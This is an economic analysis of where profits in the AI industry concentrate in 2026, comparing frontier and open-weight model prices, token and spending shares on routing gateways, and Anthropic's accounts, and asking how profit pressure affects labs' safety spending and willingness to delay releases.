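# Where profits in AI concentrate, and what that means for frontier safety spending

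## Frontier models, cheaper models and what counts as safety spending

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date, and a frontier lab is a company that develops such models. The leading frontier labs in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Developing these models costs billions of dollars, which the labs try to earn back by selling access. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $105 billion in August 2026. The labs compete with one another and with the developers of a growing number of cheaper models, many of which anyone can download for free.

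The same companies pay for much of the work of keeping their models from doing serious harm. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model, people could misuse the model's skills in biology, chemistry and computer security to build bioweapons or mount wide-reaching cyberattacks. A model could also do harm by pursuing goals its developers never intended, and the effort to prevent this is called alignment. How much a lab spends on preventing these harms, and how long it will hold back a model it has doubts about, are partly commercial decisions, so it matters which companies make money in AI and how secure their profits are.

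### How a lab makes a model and sells it

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer adjusts by running enormous amounts of text through specialized chips. This produces a raw model that only continues whatever text it receives. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. The alignment researcher Jan Leike lists the steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay written when ChatGPT was new. Staff collect prompts and example answers and train the model on them. They then ask people to judge which of several answers is best, and train a second model to predict those judgements. They use the second model's scores to train the first, and ask people to evaluate the result.

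A lab pays to develop a model before the first sale and cannot recover the money if the model fails. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), an economic study of model prices, puts the cost of training a single model at between $1 million and $400 million. A lab's total development spending is much higher because it also covers experiments and abandoned attempts. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to press reports gathered in Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*.

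Once the model exists, each use adds a small cost. Labs measure use in tokens, which are roughly short words or parts of words. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that writing tokens costs more than reading them because the chips read a prompt in one parallel pass but produce the answer one token at a time, and every token requires another trip through the model's parameters in memory. Labs keep this cost down by batching requests, so that one read of the parameters serves many customers at once. The cost per token therefore depends heavily on how busy the chips are.

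The cost of serving a model also depends on its size, or more exactly on how many parameters it uses for each token, since many designs use only a fraction of them. The LessWrong post *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* roughly estimates that a model using 50 billion parameters per token might cost $0.02 per million input tokens to serve on recent chips, or $0.06 on older ones. Its figures imply a cost of around $1 for a model that uses a trillion. These are an outsider's estimates, and the real costs are trade secrets.

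Frontier labs have a huge fixed cost and a small cost per unit, a bit like drug companies or film studios. They have to charge well above the serving cost to recover what they spent on development, while a competitor that never paid for the development can charge less.

InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes three ways Anthropic sells access to its models. The largest by revenue is charging by the token for use of a programming interface, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Large customers can also reserve capacity at a fixed rate, and individuals can subscribe, starting at $20 a month. The choice between token pricing and subscriptions affects profit because heavy users pay for their extra use under token pricing, whereas the lab covers that cost under a flat fee. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell access to labs' models.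 This makes the labs' accounts hard to compare because, as You and Bye point out, Anthropic books the full amount the customer pays on a sale through a cloud platform, while OpenAI books only its own share.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (also called weights), so any company can run the model and sell access to it. People often call such models open source, but the Yicai reporter 吕 (2026), in *开源“围剿”闭源，中国大模型掀翻硅谷定价逻辑*, notes that most fall short of that because their developers keep the training code and data private. A current example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which is free to download but expensive to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and analysts cited in Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue sharing deals with US tech giants* expect few users to run it on their own machines. Most will buy access from a company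 that hosts it. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison (2026) found seven hosts already offering K3 on one marketplace, most at the same price.

The developer may get nothing from those sales. Cloud platforms that host Chinese open-weight models usually pay no licence fee, according to a September 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium, summarized in Huxiu's *月之暗面、智谱收入更少，为什么比OpenAI卖得更贵* (2026). Moonshot is trying to change this with its K3 licence, which requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement first. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low", as almost every cloud platform in the business exceeds it. Developers of open-weight models also have other income. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists five sources at the leading Chinese AI companies: consumer apps, access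 to models, work for businesses and governments, licensing, and indirect gains through cloud services and advertising.

### Frontier, sub-frontier and specialized models

Claude Fable 5.2 is a frontier model, and so is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents as the company's most capable. The definition includes "at or near" because no model leads on everything. In Anthropic's own table of test results, Fable 5.2 ranks first on most tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on a test of business workflows, and Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher on one measure of office work. Opus 5.5 is close enough to the top that it could be called either a frontier model or a cheaper one.

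A sub-frontier model is cheaper and less capable than the frontier models of its date. Some come from the frontier labs. LLM Reference's *GPT-6 Models by OpenAI* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at a hundredth of Astra's price per token. Others are open-weight, such as Kimi K3, which only just counts as sub-frontier. On its release, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found it comparable to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which OpenAI and Anthropic have since surpassed. Meta's Muse Glimmer is much smaller, with about 30 billion parameters, and can run on a user's own hardware.

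Specialized models do one kind of work. Qwen 3 Coder Next, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a cheap programming model that Digital Applied describes as purpose-built for code editors. Most specialized models count as sub-frontier because they are weaker outside their own field. A few are strong within it, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, a computer security model that appears in Anthropic's test table beside Anthropic's own best security model.

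Du sorts models by price instead. Flagship models cost more than $5 per million input tokens, economy models cost less than $0.50, and mid-tier models fall in between. This is convenient for studying prices but a poor basis for asking what superior capability is worth, because a model that lost its price premium would drop out of the flagship tier by definition. This report therefore sorts models by capability and treats price as something to explain.

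Today's frontier model becomes sub-frontier when better ones appear. At any moment, a lab is selling its capability lead, the difference between its best model and the best cheaper alternative a buyer could use. Researchers often express this lead as time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first part of 2026.

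### Gross margin and operating margin

Arguments about AI companies commonly use two measures of profit, and people who quote different ones often misunderstand each other. A hypothetical lab's accounts for one year show how the measures differ.

| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Cost of serving customers | −4 |
| Gross profit | 6 |
| Research and training | −5 |
| Sales, administration and other costs | −2 |
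| Operating result | −1 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, here 60%. Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including research and training, here −10%. The lab earns a healthy gross profit on the tokens it sells but loses money overall because it spends heavily on the next model. If it cut research and training to $2 billion, it would report an operating profit of $2 billion, at least until its models fell behind.

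Now suppose that cheap rivals force the lab to cut its prices by 20%, while customers use as many tokens as before. Revenue drops to $8 billion and serving costs stay at $4 billion. Gross margin falls from 60% to 50%, and the operating loss triples to $3 billion. To get its gross profit back to $6 billion, the lab would have to sell 50% more tokens or find a cheaper way to serve them. PitchBook says that price cuts reduce gross margin unless better hardware or fuller use of chips offsets them.

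Anthropic reports a single expense for computing and infrastructure, and the research firm Sacra cautions that it includes more than the cost of serving customers, so nobody can derive a gross margin from it. Safety spending is even harder to identify. Epoch AI sorts the spending of three AI companies into computing for research, computing for customers, staff and a remainder, and safety work could fall under any of the four. The salaries of safety researchers count as staff spending and their experiments as research computing, and a research team costs the same however many tokens the lab sells. A filter that checks every request for signs of bomb-making runs each time a customer uses the model, so it adds to the cost of each token and lowers the gross margin.

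### Spending, delay and corner-cutting

"Investing in safety" can mean several things, and a lab may do well on one while doing badly on another.

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power a lab uses to make its models less likely to cause serious harm. It covers research, testing, safeguards and security. It does not include the cost of delay, which is the revenue and market position a lab gives up by releasing a model later. Corner-cutting means releasing a model with less testing or weaker safeguards than the lab would otherwise have thought necessary.

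Leike's essay draws similar distinctions between three kinds of alignment tax. An alignment tax is anything extra that developers spend or give up to make a system aligned, and LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* stresses that this includes their time and the system's performance as well as money. Leike's development tax is the effort and expense of the work, which corresponds to safety spending. The time-to-deployment tax is the wait between having a raw model and having one fit to release. The performance tax is whatever the model does worse because of the safety work, and this is the tax that a lab avoids by weakening its safeguards.

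Leike guessed that the whole effort of turning GPT-3, OpenAI's raw model of 2020, into the instruction-following InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. The process first took about nine months. Later OpenAI could do it in three because it reused data and code. Leike doubted that such savings would continue, since models that can do work people struggle to check will need new methods.

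Suppose the invented lab spends $300 million a year on safety and has a new model ready that would add $200 million a month in revenue and $80 million a month in serving costs. Three more months of testing would cost it $360 million in gross profit, more than its annual safety budget, and this loss would not appear in its accounts. One lab could double its safety budget and still refuse to delay a release, while another could have a small safety team and a chief executive who listens when the team asks for more time. A ranking based on published budgets, where they exist, would put the first lab higher, which isn't obviously right.

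The categories overlap. Spending more on testers can shorten the time testing takes. Some safety work also improves the product. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, so whether its cost counts as safety spending or ordinary product development is a matter of judgement. Corner-cutting is the hardest category to identify from outside. Anthropic diverts many biology and security questions from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, which is a loss for scientists with legitimate questions, and it has adjusted the biology safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 to stop fewer harmless requests. That adjustment could mean that the safeguards are more accurate or that the standards are lower, and a customer who notices only that refusals are rarer can't tell which.

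### Four links between profits and safety

If cheaper models reduce frontier labs' profits, or if those profits keep growing, how willing will the labs be to pay for safety work, delay a release, or resist cutting corners?

Profit is not the only thing that moves these companies. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed in order to sell shares to the public, describes a public benefit corporation, which has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. But balancing still leaves the financial interests on the scale. There are four ways in which they could bear on safety:

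- Profits supply the money for safety work. A lab that loses money can use investors' funds instead, so expected profits may matter as much as current ones.
- Profits give a company something to lose. The value at stake is the future profit that would vanish if a disaster ended or crippled the business.
- Profits set the prize for being first, meaning the extra profit from finishing first instead of later in a race to more capable AI.
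- Profits set the cost of delay, because the more a new model would earn each month, the more each month of waiting costs.

A very profitable lab has plenty of money for safety and a great deal to lose, which should make it careful. But if its profits come from being ahead, it also has a lot to gain by staying ahead, and waiting before each release is expensive, which should make it hurry. To a first approximation, a lab with thin profits has less money for safety and less to lose, but also less reason to rush.

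How long profits last also matters, not just how large they are. Suppose a lab can charge a premium for a new model only until cheaper ones catch up, on a date the lab can't change. Three extra months of testing before release would use up a quarter of the premium period if that date is a year away, and half if it is six months away. Cheaper competition could therefore make a lab more reluctant to delay a release by three months, even if it also reduces what the lab earns each month.

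## What each tier charges, and where usage and revenue go

Cheaper models reduce a frontier lab's profits only if customers shift their spending to them along with their usage. Token counts are easy to find and widely reported, but they are a poor guide to revenue because a token from a top model can cost dozens of times as much as one from a cheap model.

### Prices by tier

The most systematic figures on price trends come from Du. One dataset covers input prices for 318 models on 28 March 2026, which ranged from $0.01 to $150 per million tokens, with a median of $0.27. Because those prices are from a single day, Du bases the trends on a much smaller, hand-compiled list of about 60 prices from 2020 to 2026.

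For each price tier, Du fits the curve P(t) = P₀ · e^(−λt), where P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and λ sets how fast the price falls. A price on this curve drops by the same percentage every year and halves every ln 2 / λ years.

| Tier | Prices in the sample | Half-life (years) | Implied fall per year | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 23 | 1.10 | 47% | 0.19 |
| Mid | 25 | 1.55 | 36% | 0.31 |
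| Flagship | 12 | 3.59 | 18% | 0.03 |

R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the curve explains. In the flagship tier it is 3%, so the half-life of 3.59 years means almost nothing, and Du accepts that the curve doesn't apply there. Even in the economy tier, the curve leaves about four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Du also resampled the data 1,000 times and reports that prices fell in every resample, in all three tiers. That is hard to believe for the flagship tier, because with 12 prices and so weak a trend, a fair number of resamples should show prices rising.

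The study also applies its tiers inconsistently. The mid tier is supposed to hold models that cost between $0.50 and $5, yet its curve starts at about $61 in June 2020, when GPT-3 cost $60. Du's example of a mid-tier price path also includes GPT-4 at $30, though the study elsewhere lists GPT-4 as a flagship. The half-lives are rough descriptions of a small, mixed sample and are not a sound basis for forecasts.

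The price of a given level of capability falls very quickly, but the price of the best model on sale hasn't followed any clear trend. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. In February 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 that same month at $75.

Du also estimates that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, cost customers 31.5 times as much as other models. That figure averages four quarterly ratios, which range from 0.5 to 83 and are each based on the price of a single reasoning model. The lowest ratio comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that launched at $0.55 when OpenAI's o1 cost $15. One quarter later, the ratio rose to 23 with OpenAI's o3. Du argues that R1's price proves the premium came from market power, because no company could profitably sell reasoning at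 $0.55 if it were expensive to provide. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit at that price, which Du doesn't show.

### What one coding task costs

Prices in the second half of 2026 vary just as widely. Tunguz, an investor who tracks model usage, put Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's top model, at about $20 per million tokens in August, counting input and output together. Anthropic's Opus 5 costs roughly half as much per token, according to Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open-weight model that costs 30% as much as Fable 5 and scores only two points lower on Artificial Analysis's capability index. Tunguz estimates that the mix of models developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, cost about $0.50 per million tokens.

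Suppose a coding task takes a million tokens whichever model does it.

| Model | Price per token relative to Fable 5 | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | $20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 50% | about $10 |
| Open-weight model two points behind Fable 5 | 30% | $6 |
| Typical mix on OpenRouter | 2.5% | $0.50 |

In practice, the number of tokens used varies a lot between models. At 30% of the price per token, the open-weight model costs more overall once it needs more than 3.3 times as many tokens, which could happen if it often has to start again. Newer open-weight models use far more tokens than older ones. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, K2.5, because customers gave it long agent work from the start.

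The list price also leaves out discounts for repeated text. Labs charge less for text the model has recently processed, and a coding agent sends the same files back to the model at every step. Anthropic cut the charge for such text by 75% when it released Fable 5.1 in September, according to 机器之心's *Astra两周抢走13%份额，Anthropic或提前发新模型* (2026). This could be a large price cut for coding agents.

Open-weight models vary widely in price. Tunguz found in July that, for a mix of 90% input and 10% output tokens, the median open-weight model near the frontier was only about 15% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek V4 Flash was about 90% cheaper. Near-frontier and low-priced open-weight models compete for different work and have had quite different effects on where the money goes.

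### Tokens on OpenRouter

OpenRouter lets developers use hundreds of models through one account and publishes weekly token counts. Its study of 100 trillion tokens found that Chinese open-weight models processed 1.2% of its traffic in late 2024. In 2025 their weekly share averaged 13% and at times came close to 30%. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports these figures, but the percentage in its headline is a share of OpenRouter's traffic, not of global usage.

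The share kept rising in 2026. By mid-April, Chinese open-weight labs accounted for more than half of the tokens from the nine largest vendors, according to Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026). In a June snapshot, Tunguz found that open-weight models from all countries generated 69.1% of the tokens from named models. Some of this growth came from promotions. Dataconomy notes that developer tools raised the token count of the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 by offering it for free. Tunguz also finds that usage surges after each launch, when developers test the new model on a large scale.

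In one week of August, the average token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored about 77% as high as the best model available anywhere and cost about a fortieth as much as Fable 5. Many jobs evidently don't need the best model, but customers who wanted one accounted for a noticeable share of spending. 机器之心 reports that, by OpenRouter's count, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 13% of enterprise AI spending within about two weeks of its September release, and Anthropic's Fable models took another 8%.

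### Tokens and dollars on Vercel's gateway

Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar service called AI Gateway and publishes monthly shares of both spending and tokens. Its index shows most clearly how far usage and spending have diverged.

| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
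| August | 56% | 14% |

The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), and Kitson reports the August figures. The open-weight share has kept growing since, and in October heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) put it above 70% of tokens.

The columns differ because closed models charge more per token. In August, closed models accounted for 44% of tokens and 86% of spending, while open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending. From these shares, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calculates in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that a closed token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one.

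Until June, open-weight models gained usage but almost no revenue. DeepSeek went from less than 1% of the gateway's tokens in April to a quarter in July, but its share of spending barely moved. Spending on open-weight models rose in July, almost entirely because of two new models for long agent tasks, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 (from the Chinese company Z.ai). Customers paid more than eleven times as much per token for these as for DeepSeek's models. Vercel concludes that they are the first open-weight models to do a meaningful share of the work that used to go to closed labs, which seems right. DeepSeek was mostly taking low-priced consumer work from Google. K3 and GLM 5.2 threaten frontier revenue more, because their prices are high enough that a customer's switch shifts a significant amount of spending.

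Anthropic's share of spending on this gateway has held up so far, at 61% in June, 65% in July and 64% in August. In July it earned that share with 30% of the tokens, and its customers paid 4.4 times the average price that other labs' customers paid. The gap between usage and revenue was widest in coding, where DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens in July and Anthropic received more than 80% of the spending. The four largest frontier labs' combined share of spending fell from 95% in June to 89% in July, and Google accounted for most of the decline.

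The four frontier labs' share of spending on the gateway fell six points from June to July, but they took in 28% more money because total spending grew 37%. Suppose customers spent $100 in June. About $95 went to the frontier labs and a little under $4 to the open-weight labs. In July, customers spent $137, of which about $122 went to the frontier labs and about $12 to the open-weight labs.

The average price per token on the gateway fell 13.6% in July because customers chose cheaper models more often. Vercel found that the average would have stayed flat if customers had kept using June's mix of models. In June, the average price that customers paid for closed frontier tokens had risen by about 12%.

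Frontier labs sell many of those cheaper models themselves. Fable 5's share of gateway spending dropped from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, and nine in ten teams using it cut back. More of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model, so much of the spending stayed with Anthropic. Vercel had written in its report on July that "cutting costs on Anthropic means leaving Anthropic", but that was no longer true in August. OpenAI sells a similar range. From 4 to 16 September, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens on the gateway and 71% of its revenue there. Its two cheap models, Luna and Nano, processed more than twice as many tokens as that pair but earned about a ninth as much revenue.

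When a customer switches to a cheaper model from the same lab, the lab earns less per token but keeps the customer and may make up the difference in volume. Losing the customer to Moonshot would be worse, so counting every switch to a cheaper model as a loss for the frontier labs would exaggerate their difficulties.

Specialized models can spread very quickly. Kitson describes Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that makes structured decisions inside software and doesn't write free text. Almost 13% of the gateway's paying teams used it within 24 hours of its release, more than twice as many as for earlier models. This figure doesn't measure how many teams kept using it or how much they spent.

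Vercel calculates spending at list prices, so its figures don't reflect any discounts customers negotiate. It also counts tokens as open-weight only when DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot or Z.ai serves its own model. This leaves out those labs' models when another company hosts them, as well as open-weight models from Google and OpenAI. The true open-weight shares on the gateway are therefore probably somewhat higher.

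### Why routing platforms overstate switching

People who use a routing platform have chosen a tool designed mainly to make switching models easy. On Vercel's gateway, a customer can change models by editing one line of code. Three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix between June and July. A company that has settled on Claude or GPT has less reason to pay a middleman, and can buy directly from the lab or through its usual cloud provider. Tunguz points out that OpenRouter's rankings exclude usage on the labs' own services. The rankings also exclude the subscriptions through which millions of people use chatbots and coding tools.

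OpenRouter is also small. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026) puts it at only 1–2% of the world's token volume in February 2026. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates the company's own annualized revenue at $140 million in July, and Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* says OpenRouter keeps roughly 5% of what customers spend. Together, these figures imply that customers spend roughly $2.8 billion a year through the platform, less than 3% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

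Asplund's figures aren't all consistent, though. Revenue growth of 29% a month for four months multiplies revenue by 2.8. Asplund also reports that revenue per token has fallen by about 60% since March while token volume nearly tripled, but volume would have had to grow about sevenfold to produce that revenue growth. The $2.8 billion figure is good enough to show that OpenRouter is a small part of the market, but it shouldn't be used to support much more than that.

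The platforms' data also leaves out open-weight models that companies run themselves or rent from specialist hosts. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that one such host, Fireworks, was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day in November just for models that customers had customized. Sacra puts DeepSeek, the most used lab on OpenRouter, at 3 trillion tokens a day there. At OpenRouter's typical price of $0.50 per million tokens, 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in about $7 billion a year. That is probably too high, since the $0.50 includes some expensive closed models, but it suggests that the hosts could account for more revenue than the routing platforms. Lambert calls the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

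Data from routing platforms probably overstates how readily the average customer switches models, but it doesn't necessarily overstate the total use of open-weight models. The market shares it shows are skewed towards open-weight models if the platforms miss a larger fraction of closed-model traffic than of open-weight traffic. TBPN Digest thinks OpenRouter's data is skewed this way, which is very likely right given how much the labs sell directly.

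### Adoption by large companies

Data from larger businesses offer a partial check. The software company Databricks publishes an index of AI use at thousands of enterprises that send requests through its gateway. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 7.3% of the gateway's tokens in July 2026 and 30.9% by November.

The July figure depends heavily on whose customers one counts. Around midsummer, open-weight models had 69% of tokens on OpenRouter, 36% on Vercel's gateway and 7% at Databricks. Their share is rising on all three, and it has risen fast from a low starting point among the enterprises in Databricks' data. The Databricks figure covers only models that the company hosts itself, so it excludes requests that customers send on to outside providers.

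A year earlier, Tully, Das and colleagues (2025), in *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, surveyed more than 150 technical leaders at startups and enterprises and concluded that enterprise spending was consolidating around a few closed models, with Anthropic in the lead. Their firm, Menlo Ventures, invests in Anthropic. The later gateway data don't refute the survey, because it measured spending, but they suggest that its picture of open-weight adoption losing momentum is out of date.

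Most companies add an open-weight model to the ones they already pay for. Sacra's *Anthropic Leads Multi-Model Enterprise Stacks* draws on an interview with Augusto Marietti, chief executive of Kong, whose software manages companies' requests to AI models. It reports that most enterprises run five or six models, usually including one open-weight model, and that Anthropic leads in Kong's traffic. Companies typically send simple prompts to a cheap model and use Claude for code and long documents. On Vercel's gateway, about one in eight enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, so adoption could still grow a lot.

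### Revenue at the frontier labs

The two largest frontier labs grew faster than before while open-weight models gained token share. By You and Bye's count, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. By August 2026 it had reached $105 billion. OpenAI's revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion at the end of July.

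You and Bye think that the 2026 acceleration may be a temporary effect of coding agents, which became good enough for much wider use around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. This would fit the gateway data, where coding is the largest use and Anthropic collects most of the money spent on it. Customers paid for new abilities that cheaper models didn't yet have. Growth seems to have slowed since. Combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to about $55 billion, and then took around four months to double again, although You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too uncertain to take these calculations literally.

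Exponential View, a research newsletter that You and Bye cite, estimates that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, so OpenAI and Anthropic have roughly half of it. The other half includes Google and many companies that sell applications, so cheaper rivals have only part of it. You and Bye say that every other dedicated model developer, including the Chinese labs, earned less than $1 billion a year in the latest figures they had, some of which date from late 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai may have grown a good deal since.

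Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all companies' market shares in percent. A monopoly scores 10,000. Du finds that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13%. Du takes this as a sign that the market is correcting itself. But Du had no data on transaction volumes and had to use proxies for market share, and the result depends heavily on the proxy. On Vercel's gateway in July, token shares give an index of roughly 1,800 to 2,000, which is close to Du's 2026 figure and indicates a moderately competitive market. Spending shares for the same month indicate a highly concentrated one, since Anthropic's 65% alone adds more than 4,200 to the index.

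### Three claims about migration

Usage is shifting to cheaper models. The open-weight share of tokens has risen steeply on OpenRouter, on Vercel's gateway and among Databricks' enterprise customers, and customers are also moving to cheaper models within the frontier labs' own ranges. The direction of the shift is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain because nobody has good figures for the whole market.

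Revenue share is shifting to open-weight labs on Vercel's gateway, where they went from under 4% of spending in June to 14% in August, but the shift is unproven elsewhere. Two months is a short record, the platform attracts customers who like to switch, and Google lost far more share than Anthropic did in July. It is reasonable to expect some of the same shift in the wider market, because K3 and GLM 5.2 are on sale to everyone. However, there is no breakdown of spending by model from the big cloud platforms or the specialist hosts, where a lot of the open-weight revenue would appear.

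Frontier revenue was still growing as of August 2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.5-fold in about eight months, far more than differences in accounting could explain. It might have grown even faster without competition from cheaper models. Revenue growth also doesn't guarantee profit.

The closed labs' revenue could start to fall if growth in total spending slowed while their share kept shrinking. On Vercel's gateway, the share of spending outside the four open-weight labs dropped from 91.4% in July to 86% in August. Total spending had to grow by a little over 6% that month to keep the closed models' revenue level. It had grown much faster than that in June (27%) and July (37%), but growth of a few percent a month would not be enough to offset a similar loss of share.

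## Who keeps the profit: chipmakers, cloud companies, frontier labs and application companies

Frontier labs collect most of the money customers spend on AI models, but they pay much of it to the companies that supply their computing power. In the latest quarters with available figures, Anthropic and OpenAI spent more than they earned. The big cloud companies and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, are very profitable.

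### Following $100 to the chipmaker

For every $100 customers pay Anthropic, about $58 goes on computing and infrastructure and about $45 on everything else, so the company loses about $3, according to the third-quarter 2026 figures in Sacra's *Anthropic*. The $45 includes about $12 in charges for a program that matches employees' donations to charity.

The $58 goes to cloud companies and data centre owners, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX. In the third quarter of 2025, the operating margin was about 35% at Amazon's cloud division and about 24% at Google's. At a margin of 30%, the suppliers would keep $17 and spend $41 on chips, buildings, power and staff. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If half of the $41 went to Nvidia, which had an operating margin of about 63% in the quarter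 to October 2025, Nvidia would keep about $13.

| | Receives | Spends | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | $103 | −$3 |
| Cloud and data centre companies | $58 | $41 | $17 |
| Nvidia | $20 | $7 | $13 |

Only the first row comes from a lab's accounts. The cloud and chip margins are a year old and are averages across many customers, and a buyer as large as Anthropic probably gets better terms. Nvidia's half share is a guess. Anthropic also uses chips that Google and Amazon design, and those companies and their partners keep the chip designer's profit. Still, the suppliers get paid whether or not the lab makes a profit.

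Many customers buy from an application company, which pays a lab for the underlying model and adds its own charge. The application company's margin depends on how easily it can change models. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which gives it more control over its costs. Labs can also compete with the application companies they supply. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal.

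Companies that host open-weight models avoid most of the cost of developing them, but so do their rivals. When several hosts offer the same model, one can earn more than a thin margin only if it is faster, more reliable or cheaper to run than the others, or if capacity is scarce. Few hosts or application companies publish accounts, so their margins are mostly unknown.

Competition also weakens towards the chip end of the chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated each layer's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, on which 10,000 means a monopoly.

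| Layer | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines for printing leading-edge chips | 10,000 |

The figure for models measures usage, and spending is probably much more concentrated, as it is on Vercel's gateway. High concentration doesn't guarantee a large share of the profit, though. Akimitsu points out that many inputs at the far end of the chain make up so little of the final cost that even a steep price rise would barely affect it, and that the danger is losing the supply altogether. Computing, by contrast, is a frontier lab's largest cost, so what suppliers charge for it matters a great deal.

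Suppliers invest some of their money back in the labs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that companies in the chip supply chain agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic alongside its November share sale. That would pay for about eight months of computing at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. The suppliers' sales therefore depend partly on their own money, and if the labs failed, the suppliers could lose both the sales and the investment.

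### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, contained accounts up to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter. The table combines figures from Sacra and from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Some of the first- and second-quarter entries were calculated from totals and ratios.

| 2026, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
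|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Share of revenue left after computing | 28% | 52% | 42% |

In early 2025, Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, both to train new models and to serve customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). That rose to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, mainly because Anthropic needed more capacity than it had arranged in advance. It spent $5.0 billion, about half its computing bill, on short-term capacity, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year contracts.

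The other main reason for the operating loss was $2.0 billion of non-cash donation-matching charges. Without them, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. By the company's preferred measure, which also excludes share-based pay, its operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

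Anthropic's reported profit varies considerably with the measure used. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) predicted a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic made about $2.5 billion on its adjusted measure and lost $567 million under standard accounting, so the forecast was far too low by the first measure and far too high by the second. Its cash flow looks more favourable, with operations bringing in $6.6 billion more than they used over the first nine months of the year.

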